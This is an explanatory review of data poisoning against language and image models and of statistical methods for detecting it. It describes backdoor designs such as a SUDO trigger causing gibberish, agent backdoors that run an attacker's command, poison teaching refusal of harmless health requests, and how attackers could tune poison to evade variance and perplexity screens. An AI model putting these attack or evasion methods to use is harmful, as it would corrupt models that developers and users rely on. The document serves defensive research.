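# Detecting coordinated data poisoning: screening single examples versus testing whole datasets

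## Data poisoning and two ways of looking for it

Data poisoning is the planting or altering of training examples to change what a machine-learning model learns. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, trace its first demonstration in deep neural networks to 2017, when researchers digitally placed stickers on stop signs in training images to teach an image classifier to misread signs with such a sticker. Attacks on language models followed, and the review covers 65 papers on them. They distinguish data poisoning, where the attacker changes only the data and the victim trains the model as usual, from model poisoning, where the attacker also interferes with the training procedure. Inspecting the training data is a defence against data poisoning, but it may miss model poisoning because a tampered training procedure may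 leave no trace in the data.

A defender can check each example in a suspect dataset separately for signs of harm. This works when the poison is conspicuous, but fails when an attacker spreads it over many examples that each look ordinary. The remaining evidence is then in how the examples relate to one another, such as too many near-copies or two features that appear together more often than expected. This kind of poisoning is coordinated because many examples serve one purpose, whether or not they look alike.

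Much of the research concerns backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, a phrase, a patch in an image or a theme. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a simple backdoor. Each poisoned document starts with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. Tokens are the words or word fragments that language models read and write. A model trained on enough of these documents writes normally until a prompt contains the trigger, then produces gibberish.

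Anyone who opened one of those documents would notice something wrong. Other designs are subtler. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted documents that read like routine technical notes and mention in passing that a certain kind of file path calls for a certain command. The trigger was any path containing a company's name, which a user's own request can include without any involvement from the attacker.

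### How poison gets into a training set

Web crawls give attackers the broadest opportunity to poison training data. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, uses text that automated crawlers gather from the public web, where anyone can publish. Most early research assumed that an attacker could get poison into such a collection. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two ways to do it. The first exploits the fact that publishers of large image datasets often distribute a list of web addresses instead of the images, and some of the domains on the list expire. Whoever buys an expired domain decides what later downloaders receive. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. The second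 exploits the periodic snapshots of Wikipedia that many datasets draw from. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in it, even if a moderator reverts the live page minutes later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have reached 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, though their estimate left out rate limits and bans.

Carlini and colleagues did not poison any datasets themselves, and they found no evidence that anyone had used the expired-domain attack. After they notified the maintainers, those responsible for six of the ten datasets studied began publishing cryptographic hashes, fingerprints that let a downloader check whether an image is still the one the maintainer indexed.

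Wikipedia is a small target, though, making up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). Graf and colleagues studied public comment sections instead, simulating the planted comments to avoid touching real sites. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the crawled pages. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages that then carried them passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying the three percentages gives about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the final corpus would have to post on about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues argue is feasible with automated commenting.

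After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on a smaller dataset, which some of them collect from the public. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, consider two ways of collecting it. In the first, contributors submit finished conversations, so an attacker writes both the question and the answer. In the second, the company keeps the conversations people have with its chatbot, so an attacker controls only the questions. The poisoned examples in their experiments were designed to make the fine-tuned model leak other contributors' questions, and they contained no harmful requests. Adding 50 of them to about 5,000 clean examples more than tripled the leakage in one model.

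Developers also get fine-tuning data from other people. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn on behalf of Microsoft's security researchers that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can let an attacker run code on a user's machine. Many developers hire outside contractors to write examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, suggest that attackers could infiltrate these contractors, but note that the feasibility of this route is less well studied than that of poisoning the web crawl.

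An insider can poison a dataset without these indirect methods. Carlini and colleagues mention insider risk but don't address it, because their defences assume an honest maintainer. A dishonest maintainer can compute the hash from the poisoned file, which will then pass the integrity check.

The attacker's route into the training data affects detection because it determines how many traces they must leave. An attacker who uses comment sections has to post hundreds of times for each document that gets through, on sites that keep their own records. An insider can add only the documents the attack needs.

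### How much poison an attack needs

Researchers used to measure the size of a poisoning attack by its poison rate, the share of the dataset that is poisoned. By that measure, large models looked fairly safe, because even a thousandth of a modern corpus is more text than an outsider is likely to place. Souly and colleagues tested whether the poison count, the number of poisoned examples, is the better measure. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 gibberish documents of the kind described above through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the text, and ran each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity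 of the model's output, a measure of how improbable the text is, by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. With 250, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Results were similar for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly affected its success.

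The figure of 250 applies to this particular backdoor. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later stages of training. Hu and colleagues did test this, with the harder goal of making an agent of 4 billion parameters run an attacker's command when a rare string appeared in its input. When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, the finished agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of the test prompts. With 2,500 documents it did so on 1.4%. These were single training runs, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but 2,500 documents, ten times the earlier figure, produced only a weak backdoor. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found in *SilentCall* that a fine-tuned agent acquired no backdoor from fewer than 750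 poisoned examples, though there too what mattered was the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. The share matters a great deal in some other designs. The backdoor in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), for example, failed without clean examples alongside the poisoned ones.

So 250 is an order-of-magnitude estimate for simple backdoors. For these attacks at least, adding clean data did not make the poison less effective, which should worry defenders.

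### Scoring an example and testing a dataset

Per-example screening gives each training example x a score s(x), calculated from the content of x alone, and flags the example when the score exceeds a threshold. The score might come from a classifier for harmful text, the perplexity of the passage, or a count of odd symbols. Graf and colleagues ran several filters of this type, though for quality and not security. One keeps a page only if a classifier puts the probability that it is in English above 0.65. Developers usually use other data to build s, but once s is fixed, the score of x does not depend on the rest of the dataset. Screening therefore takes little compute and is easy to divide among many machines. However, a document with unremarkable text gets an unremarkable score, even if ten thousand other documents repeat its one peculiar sentence.

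Population-level detection computes a statistic T(D) from the whole dataset D and tests whether clean data would plausibly give such a value. T can be as simple as the number of exact duplicates, or it can measure how far D departs from a reference dataset, which the defender believes to be clean. This approach is also called dataset-level or corpus-level detection.

*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) classifies attacks by the statistics they change. A level-0 attack changes the number of examples, and a level-1 attack changes how often some feature occurs. A level-2 attack keeps the frequency of each feature the same and changes only which features occur together. Suppose that half of 1,000 restaurant reviews mention the weather and half are favourable, with no connection between the two, so 250 reviews do both. An attacker then alters the set so that 400 reviews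 do both and 400 do neither. There are still 500 reviews that mention the weather and 500 favourable ones, and no single review looks odd. But a model trained on the set will learn to associate mentions of the weather with favourable reviews. To notice the change, a defender has to think of cross-tabulating those two features. Attacks at higher levels are harder to find because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

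Many practical methods combine the two approaches by using the other examples in the dataset to score each example. The score may be the distance from x to its nearest neighbours in a model's representation (the list of numbers by which the model encodes an example internally), or it may depend on how often the phrases in x recur across the dataset. One filter in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) flags examples by comparing word counts in the suspect dataset with those in a reference dataset. Such a score, written s(x, D), counts as population-level detection because moving x unchanged into another dataset changes its score. These methods are easily mistaken for per-example filters because they also produce a list of documents with a score for each.

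### Whether, which and who

A defender may want to know whether a dataset contains poison, which examples carry it, or who supplied it. A method that answers one of these questions may be useless for the others. In the restaurant reviews, the cross-tabulation shows that something is wrong but cannot identify the planted reviews, because the clean set had 250 reviews of exactly the same description. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) addresses detection without identification, testing whether someone has poisoned a data source that was clean at an earlier time. A positive result does not show which documents to delete, but the defender can still drop the source or return to an older version of it.

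Finding out who supplied the poison generally takes evidence from outside the examples, as it does with coordinated accounts on social platforms. When Carlini and colleagues searched for real attacks, they looked for domains whose images had changed since the dataset's release and which had also changed owner. Changed images alone were weak evidence of an attack, since more than 4 million of the 5.6 million domains behind LAION-400M hosted at least one modified image, and they found nothing that looked malicious in a sample of a few thousand domains. In a smaller dataset, only one domain showed both signs, and it belonged to a domain speculator serving advertisements.

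### Recall, false alarms and rare poison

Recall is the share of poisoned examples that a detector flags, so a detector that finds 200 out of 250 has a recall of 80%. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags. Neither figure means much without the other, since a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. The attack success rate is how often the trained model shows the planted behaviour in tests, usually averaged over inputs that contain the trigger. A filter can have high recall and still leave the attack success rate unchanged if it misses enough poisoned examples.

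Because poison is rare, good-looking rates can produce a nearly worthless list. Suppose that 250 of the 100 million documents in a corpus are poisoned, and that a detector has perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags all 250. It also flags 1% of the other 99,999,750 documents, which is about a million. Only about 0.025% of the flagged documents are poisoned, or one in 4,000. In general, with poison rate p, recall r and false positive rate f, the poisoned share of the flagged documents is

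pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

Here p is 0.0000025, so the share of flagged documents that are poisoned depends mostly on the false-alarm rate f. For even half of them to be poisoned, the detector could raise at most one false alarm per 400,000 clean documents. If the attacker still needs only 250 documents in a larger corpus, the poisoned share falls further, because the number of false alarms grows with the corpus.

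How much these false positives matter depends on what the defender does with the list. A developer who deletes every flagged document loses 1% of the corpus, which may well be acceptable. But an investigator who has to read the documents, or who wants to hold their authors to account, cannot do much with a list in which only one document in 4,000 is poisoned.

Deletion also has a weakness, because it assumes that the filter catches all the poison. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall because so little poison is enough for an attack to succeed. If 250 poisoned documents must get through, the attacker has to supply 2,500 when the filter removes 90% of them and 25,000 when it removes 99%. An attacker who can run the filter beforehand needs fewer, because they can submit only documents that pass. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker with access to the publicly released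 filtering tools.

An attacker who relies on a large number of documents instead runs a different risk. Thousands of documents that train a model toward the same behavior must have something in common, and comparing documents may reveal it if the statistic suits the poison. If half the documents in a corpus of 100 million share some feature, its count typically varies by about 5,000 by chance, so 250 extra cases are too few to notice. The same 250 cases are much easier to notice if they share a phrase that appears nowhere else, because they raise its count from 0 to 250.

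## What statistical theory says can be detected

### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose a screening score has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean documents. On poisoned documents, the mean is s and the standard deviation is still 1. In a dataset of N = 10,000 documents, m are poisoned. Consider two attacks with the same total shift, m × s = 400. One plants 100 documents with s = 4, and the other plants 800 with s = 0.5.

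A screen that flags every score above 3 finds about 84 of the 100 documents in the concentrated attack and raises about 13 false alarms. Against the diffuse attack, the same screen finds about 5 of the 800 documents and raises about 12 false alarms, so someone who read those 17 documents would probably conclude that the filter was slightly noisy.

The defender can also add up all 10,000 scores. In a clean dataset the sum averages 0 and has a standard deviation of √N = 100, since independent deviations largely cancel out. Either attack adds 400. The sum then lies 4 standard deviations above its clean average, which happens by chance in about one clean dataset in 30,000. In general, the number of standard deviations is

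z = ms / √N.

An attacker who spreads the same total over more documents escapes the screen but is no harder to detect from the sum. However, the sum doesn't identify which documents are poisoned.

The sum is a poor choice against the concentrated attack. A clean dataset of this size has 13 or 14 scores above 3, give or take 4. The concentrated attack raises that count to about 97, an excess of 23 standard deviations, while the diffuse attack raises it by about one standard deviation. Counting high scores therefore works better than adding up every score when the poison is strong and rare, but worse when it is weak and common.

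If m and s stay fixed, z shrinks as N grows, so poisoning is harder to detect in a large corpus. The 800 weakly poisoned documents give z = 4 among 10,000 documents, 0.4 among a million and 0.04 among 100 million. To keep z at 4, the number of poisoned documents would have to grow with √N, to 8,000 among a million and 80,000 among 100 million. But Souly and colleagues found that a simple backdoor needs roughly the same number of documents whatever the size of the corpus. If 250 documents among 100 million each have a shift of 4, the sum rises by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

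All of this assumes the defender knows the average clean score very precisely. A change in the mix of topics on the web could easily raise that average from 0 to 0.04, which would bring the sum to z = 4 with no poison at all. It also assumes the scores are independent. If every pair of scores has a correlation of just 0.0001, the variance of the sum doubles and z falls from 4 to 2.8.

### Rare and weak signals

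Some poison is too rare to detect by summing the scores of all examples and too weak to detect by screening examples one at a time. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, analysed signals of this kind, such as slightly raised symptom counts in a few places after the use of a biological weapon. In their model of n scores, a share n^(−β) have a mean of √(2r log n), where log is the natural logarithm, and the rest have a mean of 0. A larger β makes the poison rarer, and a larger r makes it stronger.

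The highest of n clean scores is usually close to √(2 log n), or about 5.3 when n is a million. When r is below 1, a typical poisoned score is therefore lower than the top clean scores. When β is above 1/2, fewer than √n documents are poisoned, which is too few to noticeably change the plain sum of the scores.

Whether any test can succeed depends on a detection boundary:

r = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4

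r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

When r is above the boundary, there is a test whose rates of false alarms and missed attacks both go to zero as n grows. When r is below it, the two error rates of any test add up to about 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, credit the result to the statistician Yuri Ingster and note that Jin later proved it independently.

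Identification takes a stronger signal than detection. Jin and Ke (2014), in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, put its boundary at r = β. When r is below β, any rule for picking out the signals makes about as many mistakes as there are signals, which is no better than flagging nothing. When r is above β, a simple threshold finds most of them. Finding all of them with no mistakes requires r to exceed (1 + √(1 − β))².

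With n = 1,000,000 and β = 0.6, about 250 documents are poisoned. The detection boundary is r = 0.1, a shift of about 1.7. The identification boundary is r = 0.6, a shift of about 4.1, and perfect recovery needs a shift of about 8.6. In theory, a defender facing a shift between 1.7 and 4.1 can tell that the dataset contains poison but cannot find most of it. If the same 250 documents are in a corpus of 100 million, the detection and identification boundaries rise to shifts of about 2.7 and 5.1.

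Higher criticism is a test that reaches the detection boundary without needing to know β or r. John Tukey introduced it with a story about a young researcher who runs 250 significance tests and is proud that 11 of them succeed at the 5% level, although chance alone would give 12.5. Tukey's remedy was to compare the fraction of successes with 5% and express the difference in standard deviations. Donoho and Jin make this comparison at every significance level α up to a chosen limit, and take the largest value:

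HC = max over α of √n (F(α) − α) / √(α(1 − α))

Here F(α) is the fraction of scores that pass at level α. In effect, the defender counts the scores above every possible threshold and looks for the most surprising count. When r is below 1/4, the most informative threshold is about twice the poisoned mean. Few poisoned scores are that high, but an even smaller fraction of clean scores are.

When β is above 3/4, which means fewer than about 32 poisoned documents in a million, the simpler test of looking only at the highest score is as effective as higher criticism. Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling significance tests by adding the logarithms of their p-values, fails whenever β is above 1/2, as does the plain sum.

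These asymptotic boundaries describe what happens as n goes to infinity, and a million documents is not very many by that standard. The table shows the case of 250 poisoned documents in a million, with a threshold of 4. About 32 clean documents score above 4, give or take 6.

| Shift of each poisoned document | Poisoned documents above 4 | Excess count, in standard deviations | Plain sum, in standard deviations |
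|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 | 17 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 3.0 | 40 | 7 | 0.75 |
| 4.1 | 135 | 24 | 1.0 |

At a shift of 1.7, no other threshold does much better, and the defender would miss the attack. With a million documents, a defender realistically needs a shift of 2.5 to 3 to detect poisoning. That is still well below the 4.1 needed for identification, but the gap is narrower than the asymptotic theory suggests. At a shift of 3, the presence of poison is unmistakable, yet 210 of the 250 poisoned documents score below the threshold. The plain sum of the scores fails to detect the poison in every row of the table.

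In simulations with 1,000 signals of strength 2 among a million scores, Donoho and Jin also found that higher criticism clearly separated data with signals from data without. Close to the boundary, however, detection requires enormous samples. In one detectable case in the 2004 paper, with β = 1/2 and r = 0.05, the expected excess at the best threshold rises only from 1.6 standard deviations at a million observations to 2.3 at ten billion, where pure noise typically produces a maximum of about 2.5.

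A defender who cannot identify the poisoned documents can still remove most of them by deleting a lot of data. At a shift of 1.7, deleting every document with an above-average score removes about 95% of the poison, leaving about a dozen of the 250 documents, but it also removes half of the clean data. This would work against an attack that needs hundreds of documents, if the developer can accept losing that much clean data.

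Higher criticism also relies on the far tail of the clean distribution, where small modelling errors matter a lot. If clean documents scored above 4 twice as often as a normal distribution predicts, the result would look much like an attack with a shift of 3. Donoho and Jin had a similar problem with gene measurements from leukaemia patients. Their test gave a p-value of about 0.00005 when they assumed normally distributed noise, and about 0.01 when they estimated the noise by shuffling the data. Correlation between scores is less of an obstacle in principle. Jin and Ke show that it leaves the detection boundary unchanged if each score depends directly on only a few others and the statistician knows those dependencies, which a defender of a web corpus seldom does.

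### Poison that points the same way

A single score per document leaves out most of what a defender could measure. A language model represents each document as thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Each poisoned document may be at an ordinary distance from the centre of the data, but the poisoned documents can still be unusual as a group because they all lie in the same direction from the centre.

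Suppose each document has d = 10,000 such numbers, and on clean data each number is independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The squares of a document's numbers add up to about 10,000, so nearly every clean document lies at a distance of about √d = 100 from the mean. An attacker puts 1% of the dataset at a distance of 100, all in one direction. Each poisoned document is about as far from the mean as a clean one, so a screen that checks distance finds nothing. The mean of the dataset still moves by 0.01 × 100 = 1.

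The damage comes from the shared direction. If the dataset has a million documents and the attacker places the 10,000 poisoned ones in random directions, their effects mostly cancel out, and the mean moves by only about 0.01. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, conclude that it is enough for a defender to find what they call a "conspiracy", a group of outliers that all move the mean in the same direction. Scattered outliers may be impossible to tell from clean data, but they do little harm.

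Such a group shows up in the variance. Suppose that a share ε of the data moves the mean by δ in some direction. Those points must lie δ/ε out in that direction on average, so they add at least

ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance there. In the example, the variance in the poisoned direction rises from 1 to about 100. The defender does not need to guess the direction, because a standard calculation, the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, gives the direction in which the data vary most. Once the defender has it, the poisoned documents are easy to pick out, since they lie 100 standard deviations from the mean along it.

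An attacker who knows about this test has to keep the extra variance small. Even clean data vary a little more in some directions than in others by chance, so with n = 1,000,000 documents the test can detect extra variance only above about √(d/n) = 0.1. Setting δ²/ε = 0.1 with ε = 0.01 gives δ ≈ 0.03, so the attacker can move the mean by only about 0.03, compared with 1 against the distance screen. The poisoned documents then lie only about 3 standard deviations out in the shared direction and must look like ordinary data in every other direction.

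With more poison, an attacker can move the mean further without visibly increasing the variance. A shift of 0.1 would take a poison rate of 10%. More data help the defender, but Diakonikolas and Kane show that an error of about ε remains even with unlimited data, because an attacker can add different poison to two different clean distributions and make the results identical. The remaining error also depends on what the defender can assume about the clean data. Ignoring constant factors, the unavoidable error at a 1% poison rate is about 0.01 if the clean data are normally distributed with known variance, and about 0.1 if the defender knows only that their variance is bounded.

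In practice, a defender cares more about the trained model than about the mean of the data. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) therefore applies the variance test to gradients. An example's gradient describes how training on that example would change the model's parameters. The Sever algorithm trains a model on all the data, computes each example's gradient, and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. It scores each example by how far its gradient lies from the average in that direction, squared. It then removes the examples with the highest scores, retrains the model, and repeats the process. Spectral signatures, a method for finding backdoors in neural networks, applies a similar test to representations.

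Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, if the gradients of the clean data have bounded variance, the error left by their method grows with √ε, where ε is the fraction of the data that is poisoned, and does not depend on the number of dimensions, d. Naive outlier removal can handle only a poisoned fraction of around 1/√d, which is 1% for 10,000 dimensions and falls as the number of dimensions grows.

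The Sever paper tested its method on a spam filter trained on 4,137 emails, each with 5,116 features. The competing defences mostly scored each email by its distance from the average, the model's error on it or the size of its gradient. The filter's test error was 3% without poison. With 1% poison, the worst attack raised it to 7.3% with Sever and to between 13.4% and 20.5% with the other defences. In a separate task, predicting drug activity, the poisoned examples scored well within the normal range on the competing measures. Most of those defences did worse on this task than no defence, because they removed good data and left the poison in.

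In the spam experiment, a few attacks at a poison rate of 3% still raised Sever's error to as much as 13.5% after two rounds of removal. Some of the poisoned emails were hidden because the model classified them correctly, which gave them a gradient of zero. They began to stand out only after Sever had removed other poisoned emails. A third round brought the error below 7.5% for all of these attacks.

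The method's main assumption is that clean gradients do not vary greatly in any direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often do vary a lot in a few directions, and an attacker can hide poison there. Suppose differences in topic already give one direction a variance of 100, and the defender knows that figure only to within 10%. An attacker can then add a variance of 10 without raising suspicion. With 1% poison, that is enough to move the mean by about 0.3, ten times as far as before. However, the attacker is limited to directions that already vary this much, and may not find one that serves the purpose.

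### Does effective poison always leave a trace?

The more reliably a poisoning attack works, the more the poisoned data must differ from clean data in some respect. Suppose that a trigger works in 90% of models trained on data from a poisoned source and in 1% of those trained on data from a clean one. Training a model and trying the trigger is then a test of the data, with a 90% chance of catching the attack and a 1% chance of a false alarm. Training cannot create a difference between the two sources, so the difference this test detects must already have been in their data.

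*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* gives a similar formal result, that no poisoned item is exchangeable with clean data. Items are exchangeable if swapping them leaves the joint probability of the whole collection unchanged. The result concerns relations among items, so it doesn't rule out that a poisoned item, taken separately, has the same distribution as a clean one. For example, if someone picks a genuine web page at random and submits it 100 times, each copy taken separately has exactly the same distribution as a clean page, but the 100 copies are not independent.

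Experiments on image classifiers support the idea that stronger attacks are easier to detect. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that adding more poison made backdoors harder to remove but easier to detect, while adding less had the opposite effect. It argues that studies measuring only removal or only detection underestimate defences. Its defences detected and repaired backdoored models using trusted images amounting to 1% of one dataset and 2.5% of another.

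However, the argument shows only that a difference exists. To run the test in the first paragraph, the defender would already need to know the trigger and how models trained on clean data behave. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) consider a defender without this knowledge. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and left the labels alone. The resulting model tended to label other pictures as cats when someone added a hat to them. Nothing in the poisoned dataset is false, since the pictures do show cats and people do put hats on cats.

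Khaddaj and colleagues also found a backdoor that nobody planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture makes a model trained on the original ImageNet likely to answer "tennis ball", whatever else is in the picture. In another dataset, antlers have a similar effect on the answer "deer". They conclude that, without assumptions about the clean data or the attack, a backdoor trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature.

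The same limit appears in other fields. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026), which concerns controllers built from recorded measurements of a machine, proves that an attack on one system can produce exactly the records that a different system would produce with no attack. No analysis of the records alone can then distinguish the two cases, even if the defender knows how many measurement channels the attacker can reach. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) that no backdoor detector can work against every possible attacker unless the data can take only a very small number of values. They add that detectors designed for particular kinds of attack can still work, and many do.

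These results are compatible with the argument that effective poison leaves a trace. Cats in hats are a trace only for a defender who knows how often cats wear hats in clean data. The disagreement is about what a defender can reasonably assume, and every practical method depends on some assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues found that some defences assume poisoned examples form a separate group in the model's representations, which an informed attacker can prevent. Others assume the trigger is small or faint, which a hat is not. Still others assume poisoned examples don't help a model classify clean ones, but they can help if the attacker keeps their labels correct.

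Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define g(k) as the model's average output on examples with a feature when exactly k training examples have that feature. The output in question is a measure of how confidently the model gives the example's label. The strength of the feature is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of adding one more such example. A successful backdoor has to have high strength at some k, because the model ignores the trigger when k is 0 and obeys it when all the poison is present. If some natural feature is stronger still, then it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a defence to prefer to flag the planted one. That is reasonable for a developer who wants a robust model. An investigator looking for an attacker would disagree, since nobody is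 responsible for the tennis balls.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with eight backdoor attacks. Without a defence, accuracy on images with the trigger fell to between 11% and 76%. After they removed the highest-scoring tenth of the training set (a fifth in one case), that accuracy was between 83% and 85% for all eight attacks, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier defence, which assumes that poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean ones, did slightly better against six of the attacks but reached only 71% against one that violates its assumption.

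In one case the assumption about strength failed at first. With 5% of the images poisoned, the trigger worked so well that adding another poisoned image made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The strength became visible again when Khaddaj and colleagues trained models on random 30% subsets of the data instead of random halves. Their method also treats the effects of training examples as roughly additive, so it could perform poorly on poison that works only in combination.

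### What searching costs

A trace may exist but take too much computation to find. To estimate feature strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models for each experiment, which was feasible only because the models and images were small. They then had to find the group of examples whose members most strengthen one another's effect. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently, and a commercial solver took several days on a simplified version. They instead used an approximate search that improves a random guess step by step, and ran it 1,000 times for each group size they tried.

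Similar obstacles appear in much simpler settings. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can only change labels and wants the model to misclassify one particular input. It proves that computing a dataset's robustness to this attack is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, though upper and lower bounds can be computed. In robust statistics, the Tukey median can estimate the centre of high-dimensional data almost as accurately as is possible when some of the data is poisoned, but it too is NP-hard to compute. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) describes this conflict between robustness and ease of computation as a long-standing frustration of the field.

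The eigenvector test avoids the problem because it needs only the variance in each direction, but it may miss poison that changes a more complicated statistic. For some of those statistics, efficient methods may need more data than slow ones. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016) proves such gaps for algorithms that use the data only through averages.

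When a defender searches for suspicious combinations of features, computing power can be a tighter limit than statistics. In the example of the restaurant reviews, the attacker raised the number of favourable reviews that mention the weather from 250 to 400. If the two features were unrelated, that number would typically vary by about 8, so the excess is 19 standard deviations. A defender who has 10,000 candidate features and does not know which to compare would have to test about 50 million pairs. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, the defender should flag a pair only if its excess reaches about 6 standard deviations. For the 170 billion or so combinations of three features, the threshold is about 7.2. An excess of 19 easily passes both. Adding the third feature therefore raises the threshold only slightly, but it multiplies the number of comparisons by more than 3,000. An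 attacker who relies on a combination of four or five features may escape detection because nobody has the computing power to search for it.

### Working without a clean reference

Most of the calculations above treat the clean distribution as known. In practice a defender estimates it from either a reference dataset or the suspect data, and a good reference dataset can reveal attacks that are undetectable from the suspect data alone. One example is the attacker who moves the mean of a million documents by 0.03 to escape the variance test. If the defender also has a million clean documents from the same source, the attack becomes detectable because the distance between the two means is about 3.5 standard deviations larger than chance would explain.

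But the reference data has to match the suspect data very closely, because any harmless change in topics or writing style also shifts the mean. It also has to be free of poison. If it comes from the same crawl and contains the same share of the same poison, both means shift by the same amount and the test can't detect the poison.

Estimating the clean distribution from the suspect data is riskier still, because the attacker then influences the detector as well as the model. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) compares outlier detectors fitted to independent clean data with detectors fitted to the possibly poisoned training set, and finds that the latter could be much weaker. Even so, for two simple image-classification tasks, the paper certifies a limit on the damage from any attack with a poison rate of up to 5%, given some assumptions about the clean data.

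Nobody knows how much clean data a defender needs in general. The practical test in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* requires some, but the paper gives no minimum. It also leaves open whether certain attacks are provably undetectable without clean data, and whether the amount needed grows with model complexity.

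## Experiments that screen examples one at a time

Per-example screening can be done without a clean copy of the dataset, but it requires a rule for what a bad example looks like and works only as well as that rule describes the poisoned examples.

### Perplexity and odd words

The simplest method assumes that poisoned text is improbable. The defender calculates each example's perplexity under an ordinary language model and flags the examples with the highest values. This requires a model trained on similar text, but no examples of poison. It should work well against the gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues planted.

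One odd word in a long text barely changes the overall perplexity, however. ONION, a defence that Qi and colleagues introduced in 2020, therefore tests the words one at a time. If p₀ is the perplexity of the whole text and pᵢ is its perplexity without the i-th word, the suspicion score of that word is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ.

Suppose a short film review has a perplexity of 180 with the meaningless token "cf" in it and 40 without it. The token's score is the difference, 140, while most ordinary words score close to zero. As *RAP* (2021) explains, ONION deletes high-scoring words from the inputs to a trained model, but a defender could use the same score to flag training examples. The language model has to suit the material, so *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) applied ONION to programs by replacing GPT-2, ONION's original model, with one trained on source code.

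However, *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) points out that some attacks use a sentence structure as the trigger instead of an odd word, which leaves ONION with no abnormal word to remove. Recent results are poor even for inserted words. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran ONION against four backdoor attacks on each of four question-answering datasets. In 10 of the 16 cases, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time. ONION was designed for triggers that are rare tokens, such as "cf", but it cut the success rate of that attack to 6% on one dataset and left it above 90% on the other three. It also lowered the models' accuracy by 8 to 25 percentage points, presumably because it deleted words that the questions needed.

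Some poison is more fluent than the clean data around it, so a screen for high perplexity can miss it. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, studied poisoned data that also raises a model's score on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), which gives developers a reason to use it. In one of their datasets, the poisoned examples were tweets about AI labeled "negative" whatever their real sentiment. The median perplexity was 59 for the poisoned tweets and 233 for the clean ones. In a second dataset, where the poison taught a model to refuse harmless requests on certain health topics, the medians were 35 and 92. A screen for high perplexity, with a false positive rate of at most 5%, caught none of the poison in these two datasets and 2.8% in a third, made up of multiple-choice questions. Flagging 5% of the examples at random would catch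 about 5% of the poison.

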